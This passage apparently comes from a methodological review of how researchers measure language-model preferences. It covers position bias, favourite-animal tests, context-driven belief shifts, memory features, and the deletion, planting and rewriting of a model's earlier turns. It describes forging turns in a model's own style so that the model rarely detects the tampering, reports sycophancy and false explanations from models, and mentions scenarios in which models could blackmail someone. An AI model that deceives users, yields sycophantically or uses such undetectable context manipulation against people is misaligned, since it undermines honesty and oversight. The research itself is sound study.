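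*Utility Engineering* attributes such answers to indifference. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently took the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found position bias mainly where the two options had similar value. Won and colleagues' results point to another cause, since a model that looked neutral through one interface made clear choices through another. Researchers can check for both causes by changing the stakes, as in the car example, and by letting the model reason. However, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, neither reasoning nor a warning that the order is random eliminates the bias, so researchers still have to vary the order.

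They should also report the two orders separately, because half the difference between the two log-odds is an estimate of the bias, and their average is an estimate of the preference. Averaging the percentages instead gives a different estimate of the preference. A model with log-odds of 1 in favour of tea and a bias of 3 toward the first option picks tea 98 per cent of the time when it comes first and 12 per cent when it comes second. Those percentages average 55, which suggests near-indifference, but log-odds of 1 correspond to 73 per cent.

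### The octopus test

In December 2025, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 to name their favourite animal. He asked each model ten times, each time in a new chat with the earlier ones unsaved. The models chose the octopus 37 times out of 40, and Gemini chose the dolphin the other three times. He reports the results in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025).

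Schwitzgebel then opened three more chats with each model and began by asking for its second-favourite animal. The models chose the octopus in 11 of the 12 chats. When he next asked for their favourite, they chose crows, ravens or the crow family in eight chats and the octopus in only two. Asked about ice cream, ChatGPT and Grok similarly tended to answer mint chocolate chip first, whether he began with their favourite or their second favourite.

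In the ten chats where the octopus had come second, Schwitzgebel asked whether the model would have chosen the octopus if the first question had been about its favourite. Every model said no or probably not. Schwitzgebel also asked how often they would name the octopus as their favourite. ChatGPT and Grok said never or almost never, Claude's estimates ranged from 2 to 25 per cent, and Gemini's were 0 and 30 per cent. In the original chats, Gemini had named the octopus 70 per cent of the time and the other models had named it every time.

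These predictions fit the conversation in progress but not the models' behaviour across conversations. Self-inference would produce this error, because a model that has just put crows first would conclude that it always does. A tendency to keep a conversation consistent would also produce it, without any inference about attitudes. The change of favourite is weaker evidence for self-inference, since a model that has already put the octopus second can't put it first without contradicting itself. Under either explanation, asking a model how stable its preferences are can't replace measuring their stability.

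The test built on Sean Harrington's *AI loves octopuses*, in which 22 models answered the same question 113 times each. The octopus was still the most common answer, but it made up only 37 per cent of responses. When Harrington asked for the "best animal" instead, 78 per cent of the answers were dogs, and for the "greatest animal" more than 40 per cent were whales. These questions arguably differ in meaning, which is a risk with any paraphrase.

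Harrington's wider range of models probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The system prompt may also contribute. Chat products usually add these instructions before the user's first message, but Harrington's requests probably lacked them. A name also affected the answer in an informal test in the comments on Harrington's post, where Kimi K2 continued a script in which one character asks another for a favourite animal. The model chose a cat in 17 of 20 runs when the second character was called Kimi, and a dog in 18 of 20 when the second character was called Brad.

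Won and colleagues tested the effect of the system prompt more carefully. Adding a system prompt written for an AI agent changed how often Opus picked a given option by an average of 17 percentage points. It also eliminated the model's refusals, which had made up 85 of 720 replies. A baseline therefore applies only to one model version, system prompt and interface, and the researcher has to keep all three the same when changing the conversation history.

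### How far added context moves an answer

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much answers change as a conversation fills up. They write a belief shift as

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where x is a question, y is the model's answer, ∅ is an empty context and c is the text that has accumulated. They define a shift in behaviour in the same way, with an action in place of the answer. To measure behaviour, they gave the model a task in which its choice of software tool implied a position, and another model judged which position that was.

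Some of the added contexts were meant to change the model's mind. Two models debated a topic from opposite sides, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 possibly unsafe requests that one model accepted and the other refused. In the other contexts, which had no such aim, the model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did its own online research, then answered 51 survey questions about politics. The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that changed. The persuasion figures cover only information-based arguments, one of five techniques in the study.

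| Model | Debate: stated / behaviour | Persuasion: stated / behaviour | Reading: stated / behaviour | Research: stated / behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
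| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

In longer persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated beliefs early, while their behaviour continued to change in later rounds.

Some of these changes may be noise. A model that favours one answer 80 per cent of the time will give different answers in 32 per cent of pairs of fresh conversations, and one that favours it 95 per cent of the time will do so in 9.5 per cent. The main results include no condition in which the researchers asked again without adding anything. The 1.7 per cent change in GPT-5's political answers after research suggests that noise was low there, so reading probably did have an effect. The behaviour results are less convincing because, for most models, almost as many actions changed after research as after reading, as one would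 expect if the choice of tool was unreliable. Stated beliefs moved toward the side that the texts supported, which is better evidence of a real shift because random changes would tend to cancel out.

A general context effect is a more likely explanation of the reading result than self-inference, because a model that only reads has given no opinion of its own from which to infer a preference. In a debate, the model argues for a side while its opponent presses it to change its view, so self-inference, context and compliance could all contribute to a shift.

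Geng and colleagues tested which parts of the texts mattered by masking the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. Masking did not consistently reduce the shift. Grok 4 changed about 90 per cent of its answers after reading conservative texts, and between 83 and 90 per cent after reading the masked versions. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information about the topic. But this analysis used only three texts and ten topics for each political side, so one answer changes the result by about 3 percentage points.

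Length alone does not seem to shift a model's preference rankings. *Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept nearly the same rankings when the preference question came after long software logs. Irrelevant text of the same length as the conversation is a useful control, since any shift beyond the one it produces must come from the conversation's content.

### What a new session can reveal

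Geng and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after adding the context and did not establish how long the shifts last. Opening a new session would not show this, because c is empty again and the model receives exactly the input that produced its baseline. With the same weights and settings, it has to return to the same distribution of answers, whatever caused the shift.

If a shifted preference returns to baseline in a new session, the first conversation did not change it permanently. This reset does not show whether the model inferred the preference from its own earlier statements or was influenced by other parts of the context, because the new session removes all the earlier text, including any sign of what the user wanted. It also does not show that a stored preference was influencing the answers during the first conversation.

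If the answers do not return to baseline, the cause is usually a change in the system being tested. The company may have changed the model or its system prompt, or the product may have saved information from the first session. To check for such changes, the researcher can repeat part of the baseline at the end of the study. Won and colleagues did this with Opus after eight days. Opus reasoned before answering in 127 of 720 runs the first time and 150 of 717 the second, a difference small enough to be chance.

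A fresh run is also a better comparison than the model's first answer in the conversation. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of models that give up correct answers under pressure, compares answers to the same final question after the full conversation and in a fresh context. In one small diagnostic on selected cases, 24 fresh runs of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model produced no correct answers and nine false ones. Without those runs, a researcher could have concluded that the conversation caused errors the model makes anyway.

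Agreement between independent sessions is more informative than a reset. Schwitzgebel's 40 chats shared no earlier turns, so self-inference cannot explain why the models kept choosing the octopus. The cause must be in the weights, the system prompt or the question. A model may still construct the same answer afresh each time. The models' explanations all mentioned the animal's intelligence, so in each chat the model may have started from the idea of an animal that suits a clever assistant and arrived at the octopus.

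Long conversations can also end up similar without a stored answer guiding them. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other on 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. The conversations started out alike, but each model's wording gradually moved toward a region typical of that model. When the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds, the debates ended in comparable regions. These regions reflect style and framing as well as opinion, so the finding is only an analogy for a choice between two options.

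A general liking for intelligent animals would also be a stored preference. A researcher can test for one by asking about other animals in pairs and checking whether the choices fit a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues found that a model's choices often do not. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Even with the wording and order fixed, such cycles were too common for random noise around a single ranking to explain.

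A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. A baseline of 60 per cent could therefore come from one weak preference, or from two strong and opposite preferences that each appear in some conversations. A planted turn might weaken the single preference or make one of the two opposite ones more likely to appear. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the average alone, so they should also check whether answers to related questions are correlated when wording and order are held fixed.

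### How memory features spoil the test

Many chat products save notes about the user or past conversations and add some of them to later chats, so the model's context may contain these notes even when the chat window looks empty to the user. Sessions may then produce the same answer because they share notes, and a shift may persist after a reset even though the weights have not changed.

The notes can also make a model go along with the user. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which stored information about the user's beliefs inappropriately influences an answer that should be neutral. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents with memory can ignore such information when it is irrelevant, or update it when it is out of date. In a preference study, a note that the user loves octopuses could make a model choose them in every new chat.

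A saved note about the assistant causes a different problem. If the product has recorded that the assistant called crows its favourite animal, the model can infer that preference from the note in a later session. Self-inference would then make the model's answers agree between sessions, which is normally evidence against self-inference.

Schwitzgebel left the earlier chats unsaved but still wondered whether the products were tracking past behaviour. A stateless developer interface removes most of this doubt and lets the researcher record every request. If a study has to use a consumer product, the best option is a new account with memory, personal instructions and access to past chats switched off. The researcher can then mention an invented word in one chat and ask for it in the next. If the model gives the word, information has carried over between the chats, but the product may have saved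 other details even if the model can't give it.

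## Editing, deleting and inserting the model's earlier turns

A fresh conversation shows what a model chooses before it has written anything. To find out how much the model's earlier replies affect its choices, an experimenter can change those replies and ask again. The experimenter can delete a turn the model wrote, insert one it didn't write, or rewrite an existing turn.

Editing, deleting and inserting turns all change more than the opinion in the conversation. After deleting a turn, the experimenter has to rerun the conversation, and the result can differ by chance, so it should be compared with a rerun in which nothing was deleted. An inserted turn adds text and makes the user ask for the same choice twice, so the experimenter should also insert turns that favour the model's usual choice. An edited turn can differ from the original in style and length, so the experimenter should keep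 these the same.

### Deleting a turn

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2027) deleted single turns from conversations in which a user explained a task bit by bit, such as writing code, querying a database or solving a maths problem. They replaced one of the model's replies with the word "Acknowledged", sent the user's recorded messages again and had the model rewrite its later replies.

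They did this with 237 conversations in which a model had performed worse than when it received all the instructions at once. In 151 of them, at least one deletion raised the final score. On average, 31.5 per cent of the deletions in a conversation helped, 57.6 per cent made no difference and 10.8 per cent did harm.

These figures probably overstate the benefit, because a second attempt at a task that went badly will often go better even with no edit. Repeating the same deletion also did not always give the same result, even at a temperature of zero. When the researchers ran 60 deletions with large effects three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

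They therefore added reruns that kept the original turn for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba. On a scale from 0 to 1, deleting a turn raised the score by 0.085 more than an unedited rerun did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). Without this control, the average gain was 0.148 across all 237 conversations and five models. The two figures come from different samples, so their difference does not measure exactly how much the uncontrolled figure overstates the effect of deletion.

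An experimenter could have a model state a preference and answer some related questions, then delete the statement and rerun the rest. If the later answers change more than they do in unedited reruns, the deleted turn influenced them. The model may not have inferred its preference from that turn, though, because the deletion also removes the arguments it gave for its choice. A model can also reuse its earlier text without concluding anything about itself. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a user who asked for code to analyse some data and later asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from its first reply that did not suit the new method, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was left out of the context.

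The text that replaces a deleted turn can cause problems too. *The Cost of Conversation*, a 2026 study of models that answer questions about videos, replaced earlier replies with "Noted." This improved accuracy in four of six models, but Kimi-VL-A3B copied "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of 3,218 questions, and its accuracy fell from 20.8 to 7.9 per cent. Using two different placeholders would help reveal such copying. The placeholder's length may matter less. When Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies in 264 conversations, a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the length of the original replies raised them by 0.068.

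The user's messages can also reveal what a deleted turn contained, as in "Why did you pick the mountains?" The experimenter should therefore write the user's messages in advance and avoid references to the model's answers.

Deleting an earlier turn is a limited test of whether the model reports a stored preference or infers one from the conversation. A model's real turns usually agree with its baseline, so both explanations predict the same answer, and deleting the turn may change nothing under either. To distinguish them, the experimenter needs an earlier turn that contradicts the baseline.

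### Planting a turn against the usual choice

The benchmark of everyday choices, including indie games, provides such turns. Wang and colleagues kept 652 of its 1,527 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 after a consistency check. In the main experiment, they asked the model under test to write the planted text itself, arguing for or against its usual choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 then guessed which option each text favoured, and the researchers discarded the texts it got wrong.

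The study measured two outcomes, resistance and detection. Resistance means the model's final position does not match the planted one, and hedged answers count as resistance. Detection means the model, when asked afterwards, says that someone inserted part of its earlier text. The table shows how often each combination occurred when the planted text opposed Opus 4.5's usual choice. The first and last columns of figures are calculated from the study's rounded percentages.

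| Planted text | Resisted and detected | Resisted only | Detected only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 23% | 25% | 11% | 41% |
| Unfinished answer | 7% | 12% | 28% | 53% |
| Complete earlier turn | 5% | 28% | 4% | 63% |

Opus 4.5 resisted about half of the planted reasoning and detected 34 per cent of it. It resisted a fifth of the unfinished answers and detected 35 per cent, and it resisted a third of the complete turns and detected 9 per cent. It never flagged its own text as planted. The unfinished answers may have been hardest to resist because the model first had to complete a sentence in favour of the other option.

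Across eight models, the three kinds of planted text and both directions, the correlation between resistance and detection accuracy was only 0.08. Models therefore did not generally resist the edit more often in the conditions where they noticed it more often.

Detection and resistance go together in some individual replies. Opus 4.5 resisted more than half of the planted turns it detected and about 31 per cent of those it did not. But the question about tampering came after the final answer, so resisting a turn may have led the model to detect it. A model that has just contradicted its earlier turn has a new reason to doubt that it wrote that turn. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged a planted turn, it cited a contradiction in 50 per cent of cases and an unfamiliar style in 69 per cent.

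### Why a return to the usual choice is evidence

After a planted turn that praises blockbuster games, the model should keep favouring blockbusters if it infers its preferences from its own earlier turns, or if it is simply influenced by the context. If it returns to indie games more often than a model without a prior leaning would, something outside the conversation must be causing this, probably a stored preference.

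Another explanation is that the model may take the phrase "one final answer" as a hint to change its answer. When the earlier turn was Opus 4.5's own, it changed its answer only about 1 per cent of the time. This control is weaker than it looks, because a hint too weak to change a firm choice might still affect the answer when the planted turn conflicts with the stored preference. A better test would have the user welcome the planted choice.

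A model may also return to its original answer because of position bias. The original question is still in the context with its options in the same order, so the same bias could favor the same option again. Reversing the order in the edited conversation would distinguish this bias from a preference.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence from questions on which Opus 4.5 was less consistent. They grouped questions by how many of the seven baseline answers agreed, then planted opposing text. Resistance rose steeply with baseline agreement, while detection of the edit stayed almost flat. If resistance came from noticing the edit, detection should have risen too. The slope test checks for this kind of pattern, which suggests that the planted text did not simply overwrite the preferences.

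They also tried 331 questions about ethics and about the model's own aims, such as whether it wants more power. Opus 4.5's resistance to planted reasoning rose from 49 to 87 per cent, while its detection accuracy fell from 67 to 53 per cent, where 50 is chance. This shows that a model can reject a planted position without recognising it as planted. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because a model can work out again whether, for example, it is acceptable to wake a niece for school, without having a stored preference about it.

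A planted turn can strongly influence a model even if the model often returns to its usual choice. Suppose Opus 4.5 picks its usual option 95 per cent of the time in fresh conversations and 33 per cent after a planted opposing turn. The log-odds of that choice fall from 2.94 to −0.71, a shift of −3.65. The same shift would take a model with no preference from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. The stored preference explains why Opus 4.5 still picks its usual option 33 per cent of the time, but the planted turn has the larger effect.

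In 53 per cent of the cases where Opus 4.5 resisted a complete planted turn, it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the change. In 22 per cent, it corrected the earlier text. After a planted turn in favour of an open-plan office, for example, it chose a private nook and said that its first answer, which it had never given, had "leaned toward what sounds good socially". Participants in the choice-blindness experiments also explained choices they had not made, but they often stuck with them, whereas the model abandoned this one. Because the model treated the planted turn as its own, its return to its usual answer is hard to explain as a rejection of someone else's words, which makes it better evidence for a stored preference.

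### Verdicts with and without reasons

A planted turn usually contains both a choice and arguments for it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, varied the amount of argument. They gave models 240 short accounts of everyday actions and asked whether each action was wrong or acceptable. They then planted a verdict with no reasons, with reasons of the model's normal length, or with reasons twice as long. Each model wrote its own reasons. The user then asked for a final answer, sometimes after disagreeing.

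The baseline for these results is how the model would answer if it ignored the earlier turn completely. A model that calls an action acceptable in 79 per cent of fresh conversations should return to "acceptable" 79 per cent of the time after a planted "wrong". Any lower figure means the planted turn had an effect. This baseline is better than zero because a model with a weak preference will sometimes change its answer by chance.

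The comparison below covers nine models and, for each model, the stories on which it sometimes gave the less common verdict by itself. The user expressed no opinion.

| Earlier turn with the less common verdict | Model returned to its usual verdict |
|---|---|
| Ignored completely (calculated) | 79% |
| Planted verdict alone | 42% |
| Planted verdict with reasons | 31% |
| Planted verdict with reasons twice as long | 29% |
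| The model's own reply from another run | 33% |

The bare verdict accounts for most of the effect. If we treat the averages as if they came from one question, the verdict lowers the log-odds by about 1.7, adding reasons lowers them by about 0.5 more, and doubling the length of the reasons lowers them by less than 0.1 more. The bare verdict contains no arguments, so arguments can't explain its effect. Self-inference could, but so could a habit of repeating earlier answers or trust in any verdict that appears in the conversation.

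Across all 240 stories, the models returned to their usual verdict 75 to 88 per cent as often as they would have if they had ignored the planted turn. The models were consistent on most of these stories. They therefore kept firm verdicts more often, but the planted turn did not necessarily have a weaker effect on those verdicts. A fall from 97 to 80 per cent, for instance, is a larger shift in log-odds than a fall from 79 to 42 per cent.

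Reasons did less to protect a verdict from disagreement. When the user was "fairly confident" that the model's usual verdict was mistaken, adding reasons to the planted verdict reduced the effect of the objection by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Text of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument provided much of the same protection. Researchers who planted only detailed arguments could therefore mistake an effect of length or tone for persuasion.

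The last row of the table shows a method that doesn't require forged replies. The researchers had asked each model about each story 21 times, so they could insert into the conversation a reply the model had actually written that gave its less common verdict. On average, these replies had about the same effect as planted reasons, although the difference varied widely between models. The method works only if the model sometimes gives the opposite answer, so it can't be used to test the model's firmest preferences.

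These real replies also test for compliance. When the user endorsed the less common verdict, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna still abandoned it about 39 per cent of the time. A stored leaning toward the usual verdict explains this, but self-inference and compliance do not, because the models' own earlier turn and the user's opinion both favoured the less common verdict.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, behaved very differently. Huang and Zhang showed it conversations in which it had given its own less common verdict, and had the user agree, disagree by stating the opposite opinion, or say nothing. It changed its answer in one of 1,100 replies. Its answers varied on all of these stories, so Bem's theory predicts that its earlier turn would have more influence. A strong tendency to be consistent would produce the same result. Either way, the rate at which Opus 4.5 returned to its usual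 choices can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

### Rewriting a turn without changing its conclusion

An experimenter can also keep a planted choice but change the style in which it is written. Wang and colleagues had four other models rewrite planted texts in their own styles while preserving the position and arguments. Rewriting multiplied the odds of detecting the planted text by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Gemini 3 Flash showed no effect. Yet rewriting made almost no difference to resistance when the researchers pooled the results across models.

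A clash between the planted choice and the model's usual choice mainly affects whether the model resists the planted text, while the text's style mainly affects whether the model detects it. The odds of resistance were between 6.5 and 32.4 times as high when the text opposed the model's usual choice as when it supported it, but the odds of detection were at most 3.7 times as high.

The effect of direction is large partly because of how the researchers define resistance. When the planted text supports the usual choice, a model can resist only by abandoning that choice, which it has little reason to do. The finding about style is more informative, but it is an average. Rewriting reduced Gemini 3 Flash's resistance to unfinished answers by 21 percentage points, so researchers should check how style affects the model they are testing.

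Rewriting can also show how much a result depends on the exact words of a turn. Huang and Zhang replaced a model's reply with another of its real replies with the same verdict, then measured how far the user's objections moved the model. In 30 comparisons, the largest difference was 4.6 percentage points, and only one difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, about as many as chance would produce. If reversing the verdict changes the final answer much more than this, the exact wording is unlikely to be the cause.

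The simplest way to match style and length is to change only one word. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, planted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions of each conversation differed by a single token. Armstrong tested 3,600 pairs of questions on 22 open models and measured how much the planted answer changed the log-odds of "yes" on the second question.

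The first answer influenced the second, and the direction depended on the questions. Because the questions differed, the model could not simply be repeating itself, but the result still has several possible explanations. Chess is more likely to be physically demanding if it is a sport, so the model may have drawn a conclusion about chess instead of about its own views. The instructions in the main version also told it to answer as a randomly selected adult in a survey. A preference study could keep the one-word edit but use questions connected only by taste, such as mountains or beaches followed by skiing or surfing.

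### When the model notices the edit

A model that gives its usual answer after an opposing planted turn may still infer its preferences from its earlier turns. Its preference may be firm, or it may have recognised the planted turn as someone else's and ignored it. In the second case, even a model that infers its preferences would change its answer little, because another writer's choice is poor evidence of what the model prefers.

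*Thought Branches* (2025) altered sentences in models' reasoning in scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by the researchers or by another model had almost no effect on what the models did. Replacements that the model itself generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated the behaviour. Unnatural edits can therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that the reasoning does not matter.

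A model may notice an edit without mentioning it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. The model then continued from the altered text without being asked whether anything was wrong. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open models and had three of these models classify all the replies.

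Models remarked that a word was out of place in between 1 and 46 per cent of replies, depending on the model. They said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies overall. Between 62 and 97 per cent of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. When models offered an explanation, it was typically false. One model, asked how many days are in a week, found "rowboat" in its answer, apologised and said that it had meant to write something else.

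In all 19 models, the text after a swap also became harder for the model to predict, but the size of this effect did not match how often models commented. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the largest increase in difficulty but commented in only 13 per cent of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a much smaller increase and commented in 46 per cent. The increase shows that the edit affected the models, but it does not show that they recognised tampering, because a nonsense word makes the text after it harder to predict whoever wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) provides more direct evidence that Llama 3.1 70B can recognise a prefill by comparing it with an intention formed while reading the question.

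Planted preferences are far less conspicuous than "scarf", so these rates do not apply to them. Counting spontaneous complaints will miss many of the edits that affect a model, and a direct question can miss some too. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B almost never detected ordinary planted text. It flagged only 1 per cent of texts rewritten in capital letters, but 96 per cent of those rewritten in a cutesy internet style full of stutters and "uwu". The model could therefore recognise some writing that was not its own, and it missed the ordinary text because that text was plausible.

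The researchers made the planted text more convincing by showing its author five of the model's real answers to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34 to 6 per cent for planted reasoning, from 35 to 0 for unfinished answers and from 9 to 0 for complete turns. The model's resistance to the planted text also fell, but by less. Some of the original resistance may have depended on noticing the forgery, or the new text may have been more persuasive. The remaining resistance is better evidence for a stored preference.

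Discarding every trial in which the model detects the edit removes too many of the trials in which it went back to its usual choice, if going back makes detection more likely. Excluding inconsistent participants distorted the older studies of choice in much the same way. For planted reasoning, discarding these trials would lower Opus 4.5's measured resistance from 48 to about 38 per cent. The experimenter can avoid this bias by copying the conversation before the final question, then asking about tampering in one copy and about the preference in the other.

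Even then, a low detection rate does not prove that the edit worked. Experimenters can also plant text of the same quality on questions where the model's baseline is close to an even split. If the text shifts those answers but not the ones where the model has a firm preference, the model is evidently using the planted turns, and the firmness of its preferences is a reasonable explanation for why the other answers held. If it shifts neither, the edit may have failed. Experimenters should again compare the shifts in log-odds.

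Some newer models restrict these edits. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that recent Claude models return their reasoning as encrypted blocks, which the developer sends back with the next message. If the developer has changed an earlier message, the interface returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it remove the reasoning and continue. The rule applies to all developer accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For several other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced the rule to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own models.

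This creates a new difference between the edited conversation and its control, because only the control keeps the reasoning. The experimenter should remove the reasoning from both or switch it off throughout. Huang and Zhang checked whether missing reasoning mattered for GPT-6 Astra on the six stories where its verdict varied most. Under pressure from the user, the model changed its answer in 8 of 360 replies without its earlier reasoning and in none with it. The eight changes came from only three stories, which is too few to settle whether removing the reasoning makes a model more likely to change its answer under pressure.

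## Giving the same words a different author

A planted turn adds an opinion to the conversation and also makes the model appear to have written it. Reattribution separates these effects by keeping a passage word for word and changing its attributed author. If the model's answer shifts more when the passage is attributed to the model, the difference is an ownership effect.

A dispute over this kind of evidence began in 2025 with essays that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about Vladimir Putin.

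### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) took experiments in which people write essays against their own views and adapted them for GPT-4o. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him, and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. The prompt told the model that it could freely choose which kind to write, but that one kind would be more useful to the researchers. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin, based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. The model rated Putin's overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales and explained each rating.

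The researchers combined the ratings with scores for the explanations and standardised the totals, so that an average run scores 0 and a run one standard deviation more favourable to Putin scores 1. GPT-4o averaged 1.04 after essays in favour of Putin, 0.00 after control essays and −1.03 after essays against him. The essays still affected its scores when it was asked to disregard them.

The gap in scores between essays for and against Putin was 3.8 times the typical spread within a condition, far more than experiments on people find. The model's opinion may not have moved further than a person's would, because repeated runs of one model probably vary less than 50 people with different opinions, and dividing by a smaller spread makes the same change look larger.

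The shifts in the two directions were almost equal, which is hard to explain with dissonance theory if GPT-4o already had a low opinion of Putin, because writing an essay against someone you dislike should cause no discomfort. Self-perception or a general context effect could still explain a shift in that case. But standardised scores don't show where the scale's neutral point was, so we can't use them to tell how far each essay conflicted with the model's starting view.

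Lehr and colleagues recognised that a favourable essay might simply make later text more favourable, but they argued that this effect should not depend on whether the model appeared to have a choice. Their second study therefore repeated the experiment with 900 runs, 150 in each of six conditions. Half of the conditions gave the model the same apparent choice as before, and the other half ordered it to write a particular essay. Before seeing the results, the researchers predicted that removing the choice would make no difference.

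| Essay | Average rating when ordered | Average rating with apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between essays for and against Putin was 1.76 when the model followed an order and 2.32 when it had an apparent choice, so about three quarters of the gap remained without the choice. Relative to the matching control essays, apparent choice increased the shift in Putin's favour by 0.29 and the shift against him by 0.27, and both increases were statistically significant. The discounting test is designed to detect this pattern, in which a model infers less from a turn it was ordered to produce.

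GPT-4o might also have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on four measures of quality and favourability. Adjusting for these ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice. But four ratings can't capture everything in an essay that might influence a model. Planting the same essays after both kinds of instruction would remove the problem.

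An outright order shows what the user wants at least as clearly as a polite request, yet it produced the smaller shift, so compliance does not readily explain the effect of choice. More plausibly, GPT-4o had learned how such experiments are supposed to turn out. Lehr and colleagues used a typical instruction from studies of dissonance in people, and text about those studies describes choice as essential. In the replication across 39 laboratories, however, the freedom to refuse made no significant difference, so GPT-4o behaved more like the textbook description of people than the people in that replication did. Giving the model a choice in some less familiar way would help to test this explanation.

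### When the user supplies the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey argued in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (August 2025) that these results could be explained without assuming the model has a self. They repeated the first study three times, varying which side the essay took and who wrote it. In some conditions the model wrote the essay, as before, and in others the user's message supplied it. They ran one study through the chat product and one through the developer interface. In another, they put all the messages and the essay into a single monologue, with a tag naming either the model or the user as author. The model's ratings of Putin followed the side the essay took in every condition of all three studies.

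The rating changes even when the model has only read the essay, which is good evidence for a content effect. Lehr and colleagues had already partly allowed for this, because the ratings also changed a lot when the model was following orders.

Cummins and colleagues conclude more than this, namely that the shift occurs whoever the author is and reflects the model's sensitivity to context in general. To rule out a role for authorship, they would need to show that the shift is about equally large under both authors. The relevant quantity is the interaction between authorship and the side the essay takes:

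interaction = (F_model − A_model) − (F_user − A_user)

F is the average rating after an essay supporting Putin, A is the average rating after an essay opposing him, and the subscript gives the essay's author. The interaction is positive if essays move the rating further when the model wrote them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ratings were 1.0 and −1.0 after the model's own essays and 0.6 and −0.6 after the user's. The essay would clearly affect the rating whoever wrote it, as Cummins and colleagues found. But the gap would be 2.0 for the model's essays and 1.2 for the user's, so 40 per cent of the shift would depend on authorship. The letter does not report a test of whether the essay's effect depends on its author, but the data and code are public, so other researchers can run one.

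If ratings vary as much as they did in the original study, such a test with 50 runs in each of the four conditions would give a 95 per cent confidence interval that extends about 0.3 to either side of the estimate. That is enough to detect an effect as large as that of choice, which widened the gap by 0.56, but not one of 0.2. With 150 runs per condition, the interval would extend about 0.18 to either side.

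Someone who sends the model an essay praising Putin may appear to admire him, so compliance could also enlarge the shift in the user's condition and hide a real effect of ownership.

The three studies did not compare choice with orders, so they do not test the effect of choice. Cummins and colleagues address that effect with an argument instead. They call the context window "a fact, not a rival hypothesis", because everything in a conversation influences a language model through its context window. Small changes in a prompt's format or wording can alter a model's output unexpectedly, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the wording about choice was any different.

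An effect of choice doesn't establish a self. But an arbitrary reaction to wording could have gone in any direction, whereas dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict a larger shift when the writer has a choice, and the shift was larger for essays on both sides. Repeating the experiment with several differently worded choices and orders would show whether the effect depends on one phrase.

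Cummins and colleagues also argue that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, since all of it enters the same context window. But the role labels enter the window too, and a model can respond to them. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, rejected an arithmetic error far more often when a copy of the error appeared under a label other than the model's own.

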